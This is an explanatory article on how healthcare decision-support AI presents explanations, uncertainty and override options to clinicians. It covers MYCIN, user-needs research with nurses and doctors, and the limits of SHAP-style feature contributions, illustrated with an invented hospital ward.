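# Adjustable explanations, uncertainty display and clinician override in healthcare AI decision support

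## What clinical decision support shows, and what a clinician can do with it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations for a care decision. The output may be an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a proposed treatment. The doctor, nurse or pharmacist who receives it remains responsible for the patient, and so needs a way to judge the output and override it. Even if the software is accurate, designers must therefore decide how much of its reasoning to show, how to show uncertainty, how a clinician can reject the advice, and which of these can vary between users.

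### Three kinds of system

The oldest systems apply fixed rules that people have written. For example, when a doctor prescribes penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the software matches the two entries and shows a warning before the order goes through. Anyone can read such a rule, and the same inputs always produce the same warning. But the software can't account for facts that the rules leave out. If no rule covers earlier use of the drug, the warning appears even when the patient took penicillin last year without trouble.

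A predictive model is a formula that developers fit to the records of past patients. On a hospital ward, it might combine a patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and latest blood results into a probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day. Developers derive the weight of each measurement from the past records. A clinician who sees "23 per cent" on the screen cannot tell from the number alone what produced it.

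Language models generate text to answer questions that clinicians type in ordinary words. OpenEvidence, an American platform, summarises published research and links to the studies it cites. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, relaying a report by NBC News, describes a physician who used it to find out whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication. The clinician starts the exchange and receives fluent prose. The distinction between these tools and older systems is already becoming less clear. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, announced in March 2026 that it would put OpenEvidence inside its electronic patient record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

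Clinicians have taken up this last kind of tool very quickly. On October 15, 2026, *JAMA* published a study by Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues of queries sent to OpenEvidence. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over the whole period, 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million queries, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* In early 2024, roughly 70 per cent of one month's users came back the next month. By 2026 the figure was 90 per cent, which suggests that use had become habitual.

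Harvard Medical School reported that 51.9 per cent of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, a third of questions were about treatment and management, and only 13.9 per cent were about diagnosis. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine the highest.

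Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. The JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, also has a content agreement with the company, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Query counts from a server log are harder to slant than opinions, so the growth is probably real. That growth was in the United States. OpenEvidence left the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

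The study cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better because of them. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose language models outperformed OpenEvidence on all three tests. One test used 100 real questions from physicians, and twelve clinicians reviewed the answers blind. Exame reported that a later letter in the same journal questioned how broad a conclusion those tests could support. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) object more generally that most evaluations of such tools use hypothetical or exam-style questions rather than the ones clinicians ask at work. For a buyer, then, the number of colleagues who already use a product is weak evidence of its accuracy.

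### Seeing, understanding and refusing

A hospital that asks for a "transparent" system may want any of several things, and a vendor can supply one without the others. Transparency concerns the system as a whole: its purpose, the data behind it, its tested performance and its limits. A purchasing committee can study these without looking at individual patients. An explanation accounts for one output for one patient. For example, it might attribute a raised risk score to a breathing rate that climbed from 16 to 26 in four hours. Explanation depth is how much of that account the screen shows, from a one-line reason to full supporting detail. A layered explanation shows the short reason first and the rest when the user asks for it.

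A clear explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The patient's breathing rate may really have risen and raised the score, yet the patient may have nothing worse than a painful rib. The clinician therefore also needs some idea of how often outputs like this one are wrong. Probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the cases given a 20 per cent probability should have the outcome.

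Control is what the clinician can do about the output. Its main form is the override, a decision to reject, change or stop what the system recommends or does. With the penicillin warning, an override means prescribing the drug anyway. A language model may have no override button, so the clinician overrides it by closing the window and doing something else. Good information does not guarantee control, because a screen can explain a recommendation at length but offer no practical way to decline it. A screen can also have a "dismiss" button but give the clinician no basis for deciding whether to press it.

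A clinician's trust in a system is the belief that it can be depended on, and reliance is acting on its advice. They often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A nurse may distrust a risk score and still call the doctor every time it turns red, because hospital policy requires the call. A doctor may trust the same score but be too busy to look at it.

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following the system when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Designers want appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Increasing trust does not necessarily achieve this. If a hospital persuades its staff to accept every recommendation, it replaces under-reliance with over-reliance.

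The OpenEvidence figures suggest that over-reliance could be a particular worry when clinicians ask about specialties other than their own. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale.org, points out that this is where they are least able to check the reply. It also relays a warning from the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study that a reference attached to an answer does not guarantee that the software has interpreted the reference correctly, or that it applies to the patient. A link to a paper looks like an explanation and can have the same effect on clinicians' confidence, even if they don't open it.

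Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many unhelpful ones, leads instead to under-reliance, even among people who may have begun with good intentions. When staff ignore a system, the remedy may therefore be fewer alerts, whereas a designer who thinks only about trust would add more explanation.

### MYCIN and the physicians of 1980

Doctors and programmers were arguing about explanation long before hospitals used predictive models. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on infections, encoded medical judgement as if-then rules. One of them, Rule 009, concluded that an organism was *Neisseria* if it stained gram-negative and was round. The rule's certainty of 0.8 expressed how strongly the experts believed the conclusion when the conditions held, and was not calculated from patient data.

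MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration as LISP code. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would also give a physician some justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

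*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with both commands. When MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, the user types WHY. The program replies that the information will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has so far, such as that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and then displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 again) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that the category is needed to identify the organism. HOW moves down, to the grounds for something already established. When the user asks where the gram stain came from, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question.

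This was effectively a layered explanation, and it was faithful because the rules it displayed were the ones that produced the advice. But MYCIN did not store the medical mechanism that made a rule true, which mattered a good deal to students and less to specialists who already knew it. The group also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

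Shortliffe and the educational psychologist Randy Teach then surveyed 146 physicians about what they wanted from such programs. They reported the results in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981. Of the physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were from the Stanford faculty and nearby practices and had not registered. They rated fifteen possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45, so on average these physicians did not regard perfect accuracy as a condition of use. The lowest score, −0.80, was for the idea that a program should become the standard for acceptable practice.

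Different groups of physicians demanded much the same things of the programs, but academics and trainees were more optimistic than doctors in private practice about how the programs would affect medicine. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was accurate. They recommended that explanations adapt to the user's needs and background knowledge, which is more or less what adjustable explanation means today.

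The survey is rightly treated as a starting point, but it is narrow. The respondents all came from around one medical centre, more than half had volunteered for a computing course, and 46 per cent had no computing experience. The survey also recorded what they wanted, and people who want explanations may not make better decisions when they get them. The MYCIN group built explanations partly because a program must sometimes convince physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for what they do, that its advice is appropriate. Persuasion is reasonable when the advice is good, but a persuasive explanation of bad advice can lead physicians to over-rely on it.

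### A ward with 1,000 patients

To illustrate these trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose a predictive tool monitors 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. The tool flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 patients who will not deteriorate.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

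Of the 135 alerts, 40 are correct, or about 30 per cent. This share is the tool's positive predictive value. A patient picked at random from the ward has a 5 per cent chance of deteriorating, compared with 30 per cent for a patient with an alert and a little over 1 per cent for a patient without one. The tool also finds four-fifths of the patients who deteriorate. These figures all come from the same table, and a display that shows only one of them will lead users to overrate or underrate the tool. A nurse who learns only that seven alerts in ten are false, for example, might reasonably wonder why the hospital bought it.

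The table also shows how many errors over-reliance and under-reliance would cause. Staff who escalate every alert without examining the patient will act needlessly 95 times. Dismissing every alert would avoid those needless escalations but leave 40 patients without the help they needed. A less obvious error is to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, which could harm ten patients. These figures also make alert fatigue easy to understand. If true and false alerts arrive in random order, a nurse who receives five alerts has about a one in six chance that all of them are false.

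Suppose three people use the tool. The ward nurse has been with the patient all shift and can repeat the measurements at once, but must call someone else to change the treatment. The junior doctor can order tests and start treatment, but is covering several wards and has perhaps two minutes to decide which patient comes first. The intensive-care specialist knows the most about organ failure and decides who gets an intensive-care bed, but may never have seen this patient before being called. A real hospital would have to check these assumptions about roles against its own staff.

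When an alert goes off at three in the morning, the nurse mainly needs to know what to check and whom to call, and a page of contributing factors and performance statistics would cause delay. A single line such as "breathing rate rising" would be enough for the nurse, but it would give the specialist almost nothing to weigh against the other candidates for the bed. The junior doctor needs something in between, and needs it fast. A button that silences the alert until morning would also work differently for each of them, because they have different knowledge of the patient and different authority to act on the consequences. The hospital has bought one tool, but one fixed display may not suit all three users.

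## Finding out what different users need to know

The ward's nurse, junior doctor and intensive-care specialist seem to need different things from the same alert, but they are invented, so this is only a guess. A hospital has to find out what its own staff need before it chooses how to explain an alert. Developers often choose the explanation first. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, counted 64 studies that reported a method of explaining the model. Most ranked measurements by how much they mattered across all patients, and few connected the explanation with a risk threshold, a treatment decision or anything a clinician did. Such a ranking can help a developer check a model, but is little help to a nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor.

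### Listing each user's decision, time and authority

Before any software is available, the project team can write down, for each person who will see the output, which decision it informs, how long they have to make it, and what they may do without asking anyone else. The team can find much of this in the escalation policy and the staff roster, then correct it by observing the ward for a few hours, including some at night. The team should also note what each user already knows, because a nurse who has just counted a patient's breaths doesn't need to be shown the count.

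The same user can need different information for different decisions. At the start of a shift, a junior doctor might use an AI tool on the ward to decide whom to see first, and a ranked list of patients would be enough. Later, the same doctor may have to decide whether one patient needs a scan, and the patient's rank would not help with that.

Singapore General Hospital's experience suggests why these entries matter. Since 2023 the hospital has routinely used CARES-ML, a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of surgery or spend more than 24 hours in intensive care. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it. They thought it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little benefit in routine ones. They lacked clear directions about what to do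 with a result, and using the tool felt more like a procedure to complete than a part of patient care. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy also weakened their sense of owning the task. They complained, too, that the model's inputs were opaque. A better explanation could have addressed that complaint, but it would not have settled who should act on the score.

Listing users' decisions and duties rules out some bad designs early. For example, a display that only recommends a drug is of limited use to someone who cannot prescribe it. But the list describes how work is supposed to happen, and it can't show whether users will understand the display or even look at it.

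### Interviewing clinicians about a particular patient

Asking clinicians only whether they want an explanation reveals little, because most say yes but do not all mean the same thing. In interviews about software to detect cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can accompany cancer, some clinicians took "explanation" to mean advice on treatment or instructions for using the software.

A scenario interview avoids some of this confusion by presenting a particular patient. For the ward tool, the interviewer might describe a patient whose breathing rate has climbed from 16 to 26 and ask what the nurse would do next. The interviewer then shows the alert and asks whether the plan changes, then shows the reasons, starting with a single line. If the plan stays the same throughout, the explanation has added nothing to that decision, although it might still help the nurse when phoning the doctor. The interviewer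 can repeat the exercise with a patient who is breathing fast because of a painful rib.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of this kind with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The clinicians saw two patients on a prototype of a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the prediction, and the lists differed. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. This did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the prediction was accurate.

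However, the prediction was accurate in both scenarios, so the interviews could not show what these clinicians would do with a plausible explanation of a false alarm. An explanation could do the most harm in that situation.

A more general limit of interviews is that they record what people expect to do when they have time to think. The numbers also need careful interpretation, because Rahman and colleagues counted how many participants raised each subject at least once, and someone who did not raise a subject may still have had a view on it. One easy check is to send the findings back to the people interviewed. When the researchers did this, eight of the fourteen Australian clinicians replied, and their comments led to changes.

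### Testing a prototype

Testing a prototype can reveal problems that nobody would think to mention in an interview. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested one with 16 staff of an HIV clinic in South Carolina. The prototype showed each patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus, and the factors contributing to that risk. Participants worked through three invented patients while thinking aloud, then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

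The chart numbered each patient's visits instead of dating them, so some participants could not tell how old a result was. One wondered when the system had obtained an entry about injecting drugs, since staff do not ask about this at every visit. A list of contributing factors is hard to judge if the reader doesn't know whether they are still true. These users needed dates, though probably none of them would have listed dates if asked what an explanation should include.

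A good usability score is not enough to show that users find a tool useful. In the questionnaire, participants rated the prototype 4.69 out of 5 for being easy to learn but 3.75 for providing useful medical recommendations, and they disagreed much more about the recommendations.

Wu and colleagues used a static mock-up with preset risk levels and told participants that these were not real predictions. Participants therefore could not learn from experience whether the system was trustworthy. Written cases also leave out the patient's appearance. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a simulated-case evaluation, notes that clinicians could not see signs such as distress or skin changes, and that some may have rushed through the questionnaire.

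A prototype test is more realistic if the system makes mistakes at its usual rate. About 30 per cent of the ward tool's alerts are correct, so a set of ten practice alerts should contain about seven false ones. The team should also set a time limit, because an explanation that a doctor appreciates after studying it for five minutes may be useless when the same doctor has two minutes and other patients waiting.

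### Watching what people open

Observing users shows what they do rather than what they say they would do, but the observations can be hard to interpret. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, researchers timed two clinicians as they studied several kinds of explanation. Both spent more than 30 seconds on average with a method called AraucanaXAI and 17 seconds with SHAP, a widely used method that shows how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. The longer time could mean that AraucanaXAI was more interesting or that it was harder to read. Two clinicians are also too few to generalize from.

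In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded in more detail how clinicians used a working system, AICare. It estimates the risk of death for people with end-stage kidney disease and the risk of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It shows a curve of the patient's risk over successive visits, a list of contributing factors, and a short summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China, including nurses and medical students, each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with a plain display of the same data. The researchers deliberately included some cases in which the system was wrong. They obtained usable screen recordings from twelve participants and counted how often each paged through the list, hovered over the curve or compared different parts of the screen.

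After release, software can automatically count how often users open each layer of an explanation. A log could show that night nurses rarely open the second layer, but not whether the first line told them enough, they failed to notice the button, or they had stopped reading the alerts altogether. These possibilities call for different remedies, so someone from the project team should talk to a few users soon afterwards about particular alerts they did or did not open.

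### Where users' needs differ

Users' needs could vary with their profession, specialty, seniority, available time and patient. Among the studies discussed here, only the evidence on seniority includes a record of what clinicians did. The evidence on specialty, time pressure and patients comes only from interviews, and the evidence on profession comes from interviews and questionnaires.

#### Profession

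The clearest contrast is between people who use these systems and people who build them. Simone Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), and reanalysed the same interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026). The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, whereas the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures.

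The interviewer asked clinicians what they would like to receive, but asked experts what developers should tell users. Participants also discussed three templates for documenting a model, so the interviews covered transparency as well as explaining an output for one patient. The finding provides little evidence about how needs differ between, say, nurses and doctors, but it does suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on the vendor alone to list what users need.

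At the HIV clinic, staff who prescribed treatment talked more about liability and their authority to decide, and were more often sceptical of AI. Support and care-coordination staff talked more about workflow and arranging care, and tended to start with more trust in AI, sometimes without explaining why. But the 16 participants held nine roles, five of which had only one person, so a difference between a physician and the case manager might reflect the individuals rather than their professions.

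#### Specialty

A clinician's specialty can determine whether an explanation makes sense to them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers on the cachexia project interviewed 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany. The software, still in development, analysed scans to detect cachexia in people with lung cancer before obvious wasting began. Each clinician saw a mock explanation for an imaginary patient, which listed body features, such as particular muscles and organs, and showed how much each contributed to the result.

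Seven of the 13 said at first that they knew these features, and five said they knew some of them. Further questions showed that several knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the result was valid. Only two said they could, and both were among the three specialists in the sample from nuclear medicine, the field that works with this kind of scan. The oncologists, lung specialist and palliative-care doctors dealt with the same disease but did not normally work with these measurements.

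The interviews used a small convenience sample and one mock explanation, and the interviewers did not test whether clinicians who said "I could judge this" were right. The pattern is still plausible, because if a model uses measurements that only one specialty understands, listing them will inform only that specialty. The clinicians' initial answers about familiarity would also have misled a designer who asked nothing further.

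#### Seniority

In the Australian interviews, two of the 14 clinicians said that the need for explanation depends on experience. One, a senior nurse, thought that junior staff needed explanations more because they were still learning. Only three participants had less than ten years' experience, so these views came mostly from experienced clinicians. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations become less important as users grow familiar with a tool. That may be right, but they interviewed each clinician only once, and none of the decision-support tools the participants already used had AI.

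The AICare recordings seem to show the opposite. On average, the nine seniors hovered over the risk curve 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for the three juniors, and compared past trends with current results 1.69 times, versus 0.40 for the juniors. They also paged through the list of factors about twice as often. Zhu and colleagues infer that the seniors were testing the system's logic, while the juniors used its display to structure their own analysis.

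These observations are compatible with the Australian nurse's opinion, since juniors might need an explanation more but examine it less, perhaps because they do not know which part to question. The recordings do not establish this, however, because people may also hover more when a chart is confusing. Several participants called the curve messy or overwhelming when it displayed many measurements at once, and one chief physician who complained of clutter studied it for a long time.

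The accuracy results are too limited to show whether expertise changes the effect of good and bad advice, so larger experiments are needed. Zhu and colleagues compared eight clinicians at one hospital and found that seniors' accuracy rose from 56 to 80 per cent with AICare, while juniors' fell from 73 to 60 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The three juniors assessed five cases each, so the fall amounts to two answers out of fifteen. It is also unclear who counted as junior. The paper defines juniors as having five years' experience or less, which fits five people in its list of participants, but its usefulness ratings include seven juniors.

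#### Time pressure and the case

Six of the 14 Australian clinicians said that the need for explanation depends on the complexity of the patient or decision, while two mentioned experience. One nurse said that planning a patient's move to another bed needs little explanation, but distinguishing pneumonia from a chronic lung disease needs more. Seven clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. These preferences make sense in intensive care, but nobody in the study had to read an explanation during an emergency.

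In the HIV study, Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted more explanation when the system's estimate differed from their own. They offer little direct evidence for this, but quote one clinician who might click to find out why the system called a patient high-risk if the patient seemed to be at moderate or low risk, and probably wouldn't click if they agreed. This was a stated intention, and the study did not log clicks to confirm it.

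Clinicians who open explanations only when they disagree with the system would save time, but they would not see an explanation when they and the system make the same mistake. Designers who expect this behavior should not rely on the second layer of an explanation to catch such mistakes.

Even colleagues using the same screen wanted different amounts of detail. One participant at the HIV clinic wanted to see what percentage of the risk came from drug use, missed medication and homelessness, so that a social worker could try to arrange housing. The clinician who would click only when they disagreed did not want "the nitty gritty" of how much each factor contributed. The difference may be due to personal preference or to what each of them would do next, and 16 interviews are not enough to tell which.

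#### Patients

The explanation needed depends on the patient's circumstances and the questions they ask. Staff at the HIV clinic said that losing a home or insurance could stop someone from taking medication, even if their latest blood results were good. An explanation that covers only laboratory values might therefore be adequate for one patient but omit the main risk for another.

Some clinicians in the cachexia study wanted an explanation so that they could tell patients why they were starting treatment. But the specialists who could understand the list were not the doctors treating these patients. One specialist also expected colleagues to read only the conclusion of a scan report, so they would probably miss an explanation placed higher up. Whatever else the tool offered the scan specialist, it would need a sentence that the treating doctor could understand and repeat to the patient.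 Patients were not asked in any of these interviews what they would want that sentence to contain.

### Wanting an explanation and using one

A much larger survey found no significant difference between professional groups in how much they valued explanation, after correction for the number of comparisons. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, analysed answers from 287 people in Romania. Just over half were dental professionals, a quarter were legal professionals, and the rest were forensic physicians and a mixed group that included healthcare administrators and patient representatives. They rated the importance of clear explanations from AI on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating was 10, and 84.3 per cent chose 8 or higher. Nearly nine in ten said they would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it.

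Someone could read the agreement on explanation as evidence against tailoring explanations at all. The agreement probably isn't just the result of a questionnaire that couldn't detect differences, because the survey found disagreement on other subjects. For example, 78.9 per cent of legal professionals wanted dentists to obtain certification before using AI, compared with 52.3 per cent of dental professionals.

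But the typical respondent gave the highest score, which leaves little room on the scale to show that one group wants more than another. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a longer explanation and another minute with a patient. Fewer than half were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices. The survey compared professions, but not levels of seniority or specialties within medicine. The invitation went out through professional bodies and mailing lists, two-thirds of the participants came from the Bucharest region, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

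The survey and the smaller studies mostly measure different things. Mihut and colleagues asked whether people generally want explanations, while the AICare recordings show what detail people examined in a given case. The cachexia interviews covered both with the same 13 people. Eleven called an explanation essential or nice to have, but ten could not use the one they were shown to judge the result. In the AICare study, juniors rated the system's features more useful on average than seniors did (84.8 against 75.7 out of 100), but the juniors in the recordings explored those features less. A questionnaire about the value of explanations would not have predicted the interviewees' difficulty or the juniors' lower use of the features.

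Small interview studies can exaggerate differences between groups, because a few vivid remarks stand for each group and researchers who set out to study differences between roles tend to find them. Most clinicians may do well with the same short explanation, and the remaining variation may lie more between individuals and cases than between professions.

Users agree more about the need for information they can act on. In focus groups for *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, published in 2020, several participants wanted displays to emphasise this information. Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians made a similar request, and a participant at the HIV clinic told the researchers, "I need something to intervene on." The Dutch clinicians wanted much the same. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a user study from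 July 2026, clinicians valued all three types of explanation they saw, which suggests that the format may matter less to them than having a usable reason. What users can act on still depends on their authority, so the list of decisions and duties is worth making before the interviews.

### A needs table for the ward

The table below applies these methods to the three users of the invented ward tool. The times and duties in it are assumptions. The last row gives a way to test each column. All three users also need to know that ten of the 50 patients who deteriorate will never trigger an alert. The hospital can cover this in training, since users who receive no alert won't see a warning attached to alerts.

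| | Ward nurse | Junior doctor | Intensive-care specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to repeat the measurements, watch more closely or call the doctor | Which patient to see first, then whether to order tests or start treatment | Whether this patient should have an intensive-care bed ahead of others |
| Time | Seconds to read the alert, then straight to the bedside | About two minutes, with several wards to cover | Perhaps ten minutes, much of it on the phone |
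| Authority | Can repeat measurements but must call someone to change treatment | Can order tests and start treatment but cannot allocate the bed | Allocates the bed |
| Already knows | How the patient has looked all shift | Little beyond the handover notes | A great deal about organ failure, perhaps nothing about this patient |
| Needs at once | What has changed, what to check and whom to call | Which patients are at highest risk, what has changed and how fast | The trend over the past day, the treatment so far and the current risk |
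| May need on request | The earlier measurements, to read out on the phone | The other contributing factors and recent blood results | All contributing factors, and how well the tool performs in similar patients |
| May have to tell the patient or family | Why someone is checking more often | Why a test or treatment is necessary | Why the patient is or is not moving to intensive care |
| How to test the column | Watch night shifts and note what the doctor asks on the phone | Run ten practice alerts, about seven of them false, with a two-minute limit | Go through recent bed decisions, including some where the specialist disagreed with the tool |

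## Choosing the explanation and how much of it to show

The needs table lists what each user of the ward tool should learn from an alert, such as what has changed and which other factors contributed. A predictive model does not store the basis for its predictions in that form, so separate software has to calculate it afterwards. The available methods provide different information, so a hospital that asks a vendor only for "explainability" may pay for information that nobody on the ward needs.

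### Dividing a score among the measurements

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a patient's prediction among the measurements behind it. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players (*shapr*, 2025). In a clinical model, the players are the measurements, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

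To find the contribution of the breathing rate, the software selects some of the other measurements and compares two predictions, one from those measurements alone and one that also uses the breathing rate. It repeats the comparison for every possible selection, including none and all of the others, and takes a weighted average of the differences. In symbols:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

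φⱼ is the contribution of measurement j, and n is the number of measurements. S is a selection that leaves out j, |S| is the number of measurements in it, and v(S) is the prediction from S alone. Σ means the sum over every such selection, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the weight, which equals the chance that exactly the measurements in S would come before j in a random ordering.

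Suppose a patient on the invented ward triggers an alert at three in the morning. The breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 and the blood pressure has fallen, but lactate, a blood test that often rises when the circulation is failing, is normal. Models of this kind often add up contributions as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event will happen to the probability that it won't. The ward's average risk of 5 per cent corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94.

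| | Log-odds | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient | −2.94 | 5% |
| Fast breathing | +1.1 | 14% |
| Low blood pressure | +0.8 | 26% |
| Normal lactate | −0.3 | 21% |

The four numbers add up to −1.34. The software converts this to a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^1.34), which is about 21 per cent.

The order of the rows changes the percentages but not the log-odds. If blood pressure came first, it would raise the risk from 5 to 10 per cent, and fast breathing would then raise it from 10 to 26 per cent. A label such as "fast breathing: +9 percentage points" would therefore give only one of several equally valid figures.

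The +1.1 is also an average. In this example, fast breathing adds 0.9 when the blood pressure is unknown and 1.3 when the model also has the low blood pressure. Similarly, low blood pressure adds 0.6 when the breathing rate is unknown and 1.0 when the model also has the fast breathing. The combination adds an extra 0.4, which the formula splits equally between the two and the screen doesn't show.

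This matters when a doctor uses the contributions to estimate how a change would affect the risk. Subtracting 1.1 suggests that the risk would fall to 8 per cent if the breathing rate were average. The model would give 7 per cent, because the extra 0.4 would disappear too. An error of one percentage point is harmless, but it could be much larger in a model with stronger combinations.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how a doctor could misread a plot of feature contributions. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses a model of chronic heart disease on a 43-year-old whose age contributes −0.22 to the prediction. On a plot of many patients, the contribution of age rises to zero by 53, so the doctor might expect the model to give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of the paper's models, the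 plot rises with age, but the patient's prediction falls when the software increases the age and keeps everything else fixed. The plot for age leaves out the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which can also change with age. The doctor can safely infer the effect of age on this patient's prediction from the plot only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate term for each feature and ignores combinations.

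### Why a contribution is not a cause

A contribution shows how a measurement changed the prediction, which can differ from how it affects the patient. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with an invented blood test for diabetes. The patient should have fasted but ate breakfast. In the paper's formula, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat.

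Suppose the reading is 149. With the variation that Martin and Haufe assume, the probability of diabetes is about 91 per cent if the doctor doesn't know what the patient ate. If the doctor then learns that breakfast contained 110 grams of carbohydrate, the probability drops back to 15 per cent, because the reading is now exactly halfway between the values expected with and without diabetes. The Shapley formula gives breakfast a contribution of −38 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, because knowing about the breakfast lowers the estimate, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

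Martin and Haufe propose a version that treats the other measurements as if someone had set them rather than observed them. In this version, breakfast contributes zero. The method needs a diagram of what causes what that includes every important common cause. Few hospitals could confidently draw one for a ward of patients with different illnesses.

On the ward, the danger is that someone tries to lower the score instead of treating the patient. A drug that slows breathing, such as morphine, might lower the score and leave the patient worse off. "Fast breathing raised this estimate" is therefore a safer label than "risk due to fast breathing".

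### When two methods disagree

The Shapley formula requires a prediction from only some of the measurements, but most models need all of them, so the software has to fill in the rest. *shapr* distinguishes marginal Shapley values, which ignore the relationships between measurements when filling the gaps, from conditional values, which take them into account. Marginal values can mislead when measurements depend strongly on each other.

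Suppose, as an extreme case, that breathing rate and oxygen level always move together, and that the model uses only the breathing rate. The marginal version gives +1.1 to breathing and 0 to oxygen. The conditional version gives +0.55 to each, because anyone who knows the oxygen level can work out the breathing rate. The results differ for the same model, patient and formula because the marginal version describes what the model uses, while the conditional version describes what can be inferred from each measurement.

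A developer looking for a faulty input needs the marginal answer. A nurse who sees that answer give the low oxygen level a zero could conclude that the level doesn't matter, which would be a serious mistake. The choice of method is therefore important, even though the clinicians in the Australian interviews were not much troubled when two methods put different factors at the top. The project team can run two methods on a few hundred past alerts and count how often the top factor changes. If it changes often, the first line of the alert should report what has happened to the patient, such as a rising breathing rate, without presenting it as the main reason for the score.

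### Heat maps, similar patients and counterfactuals

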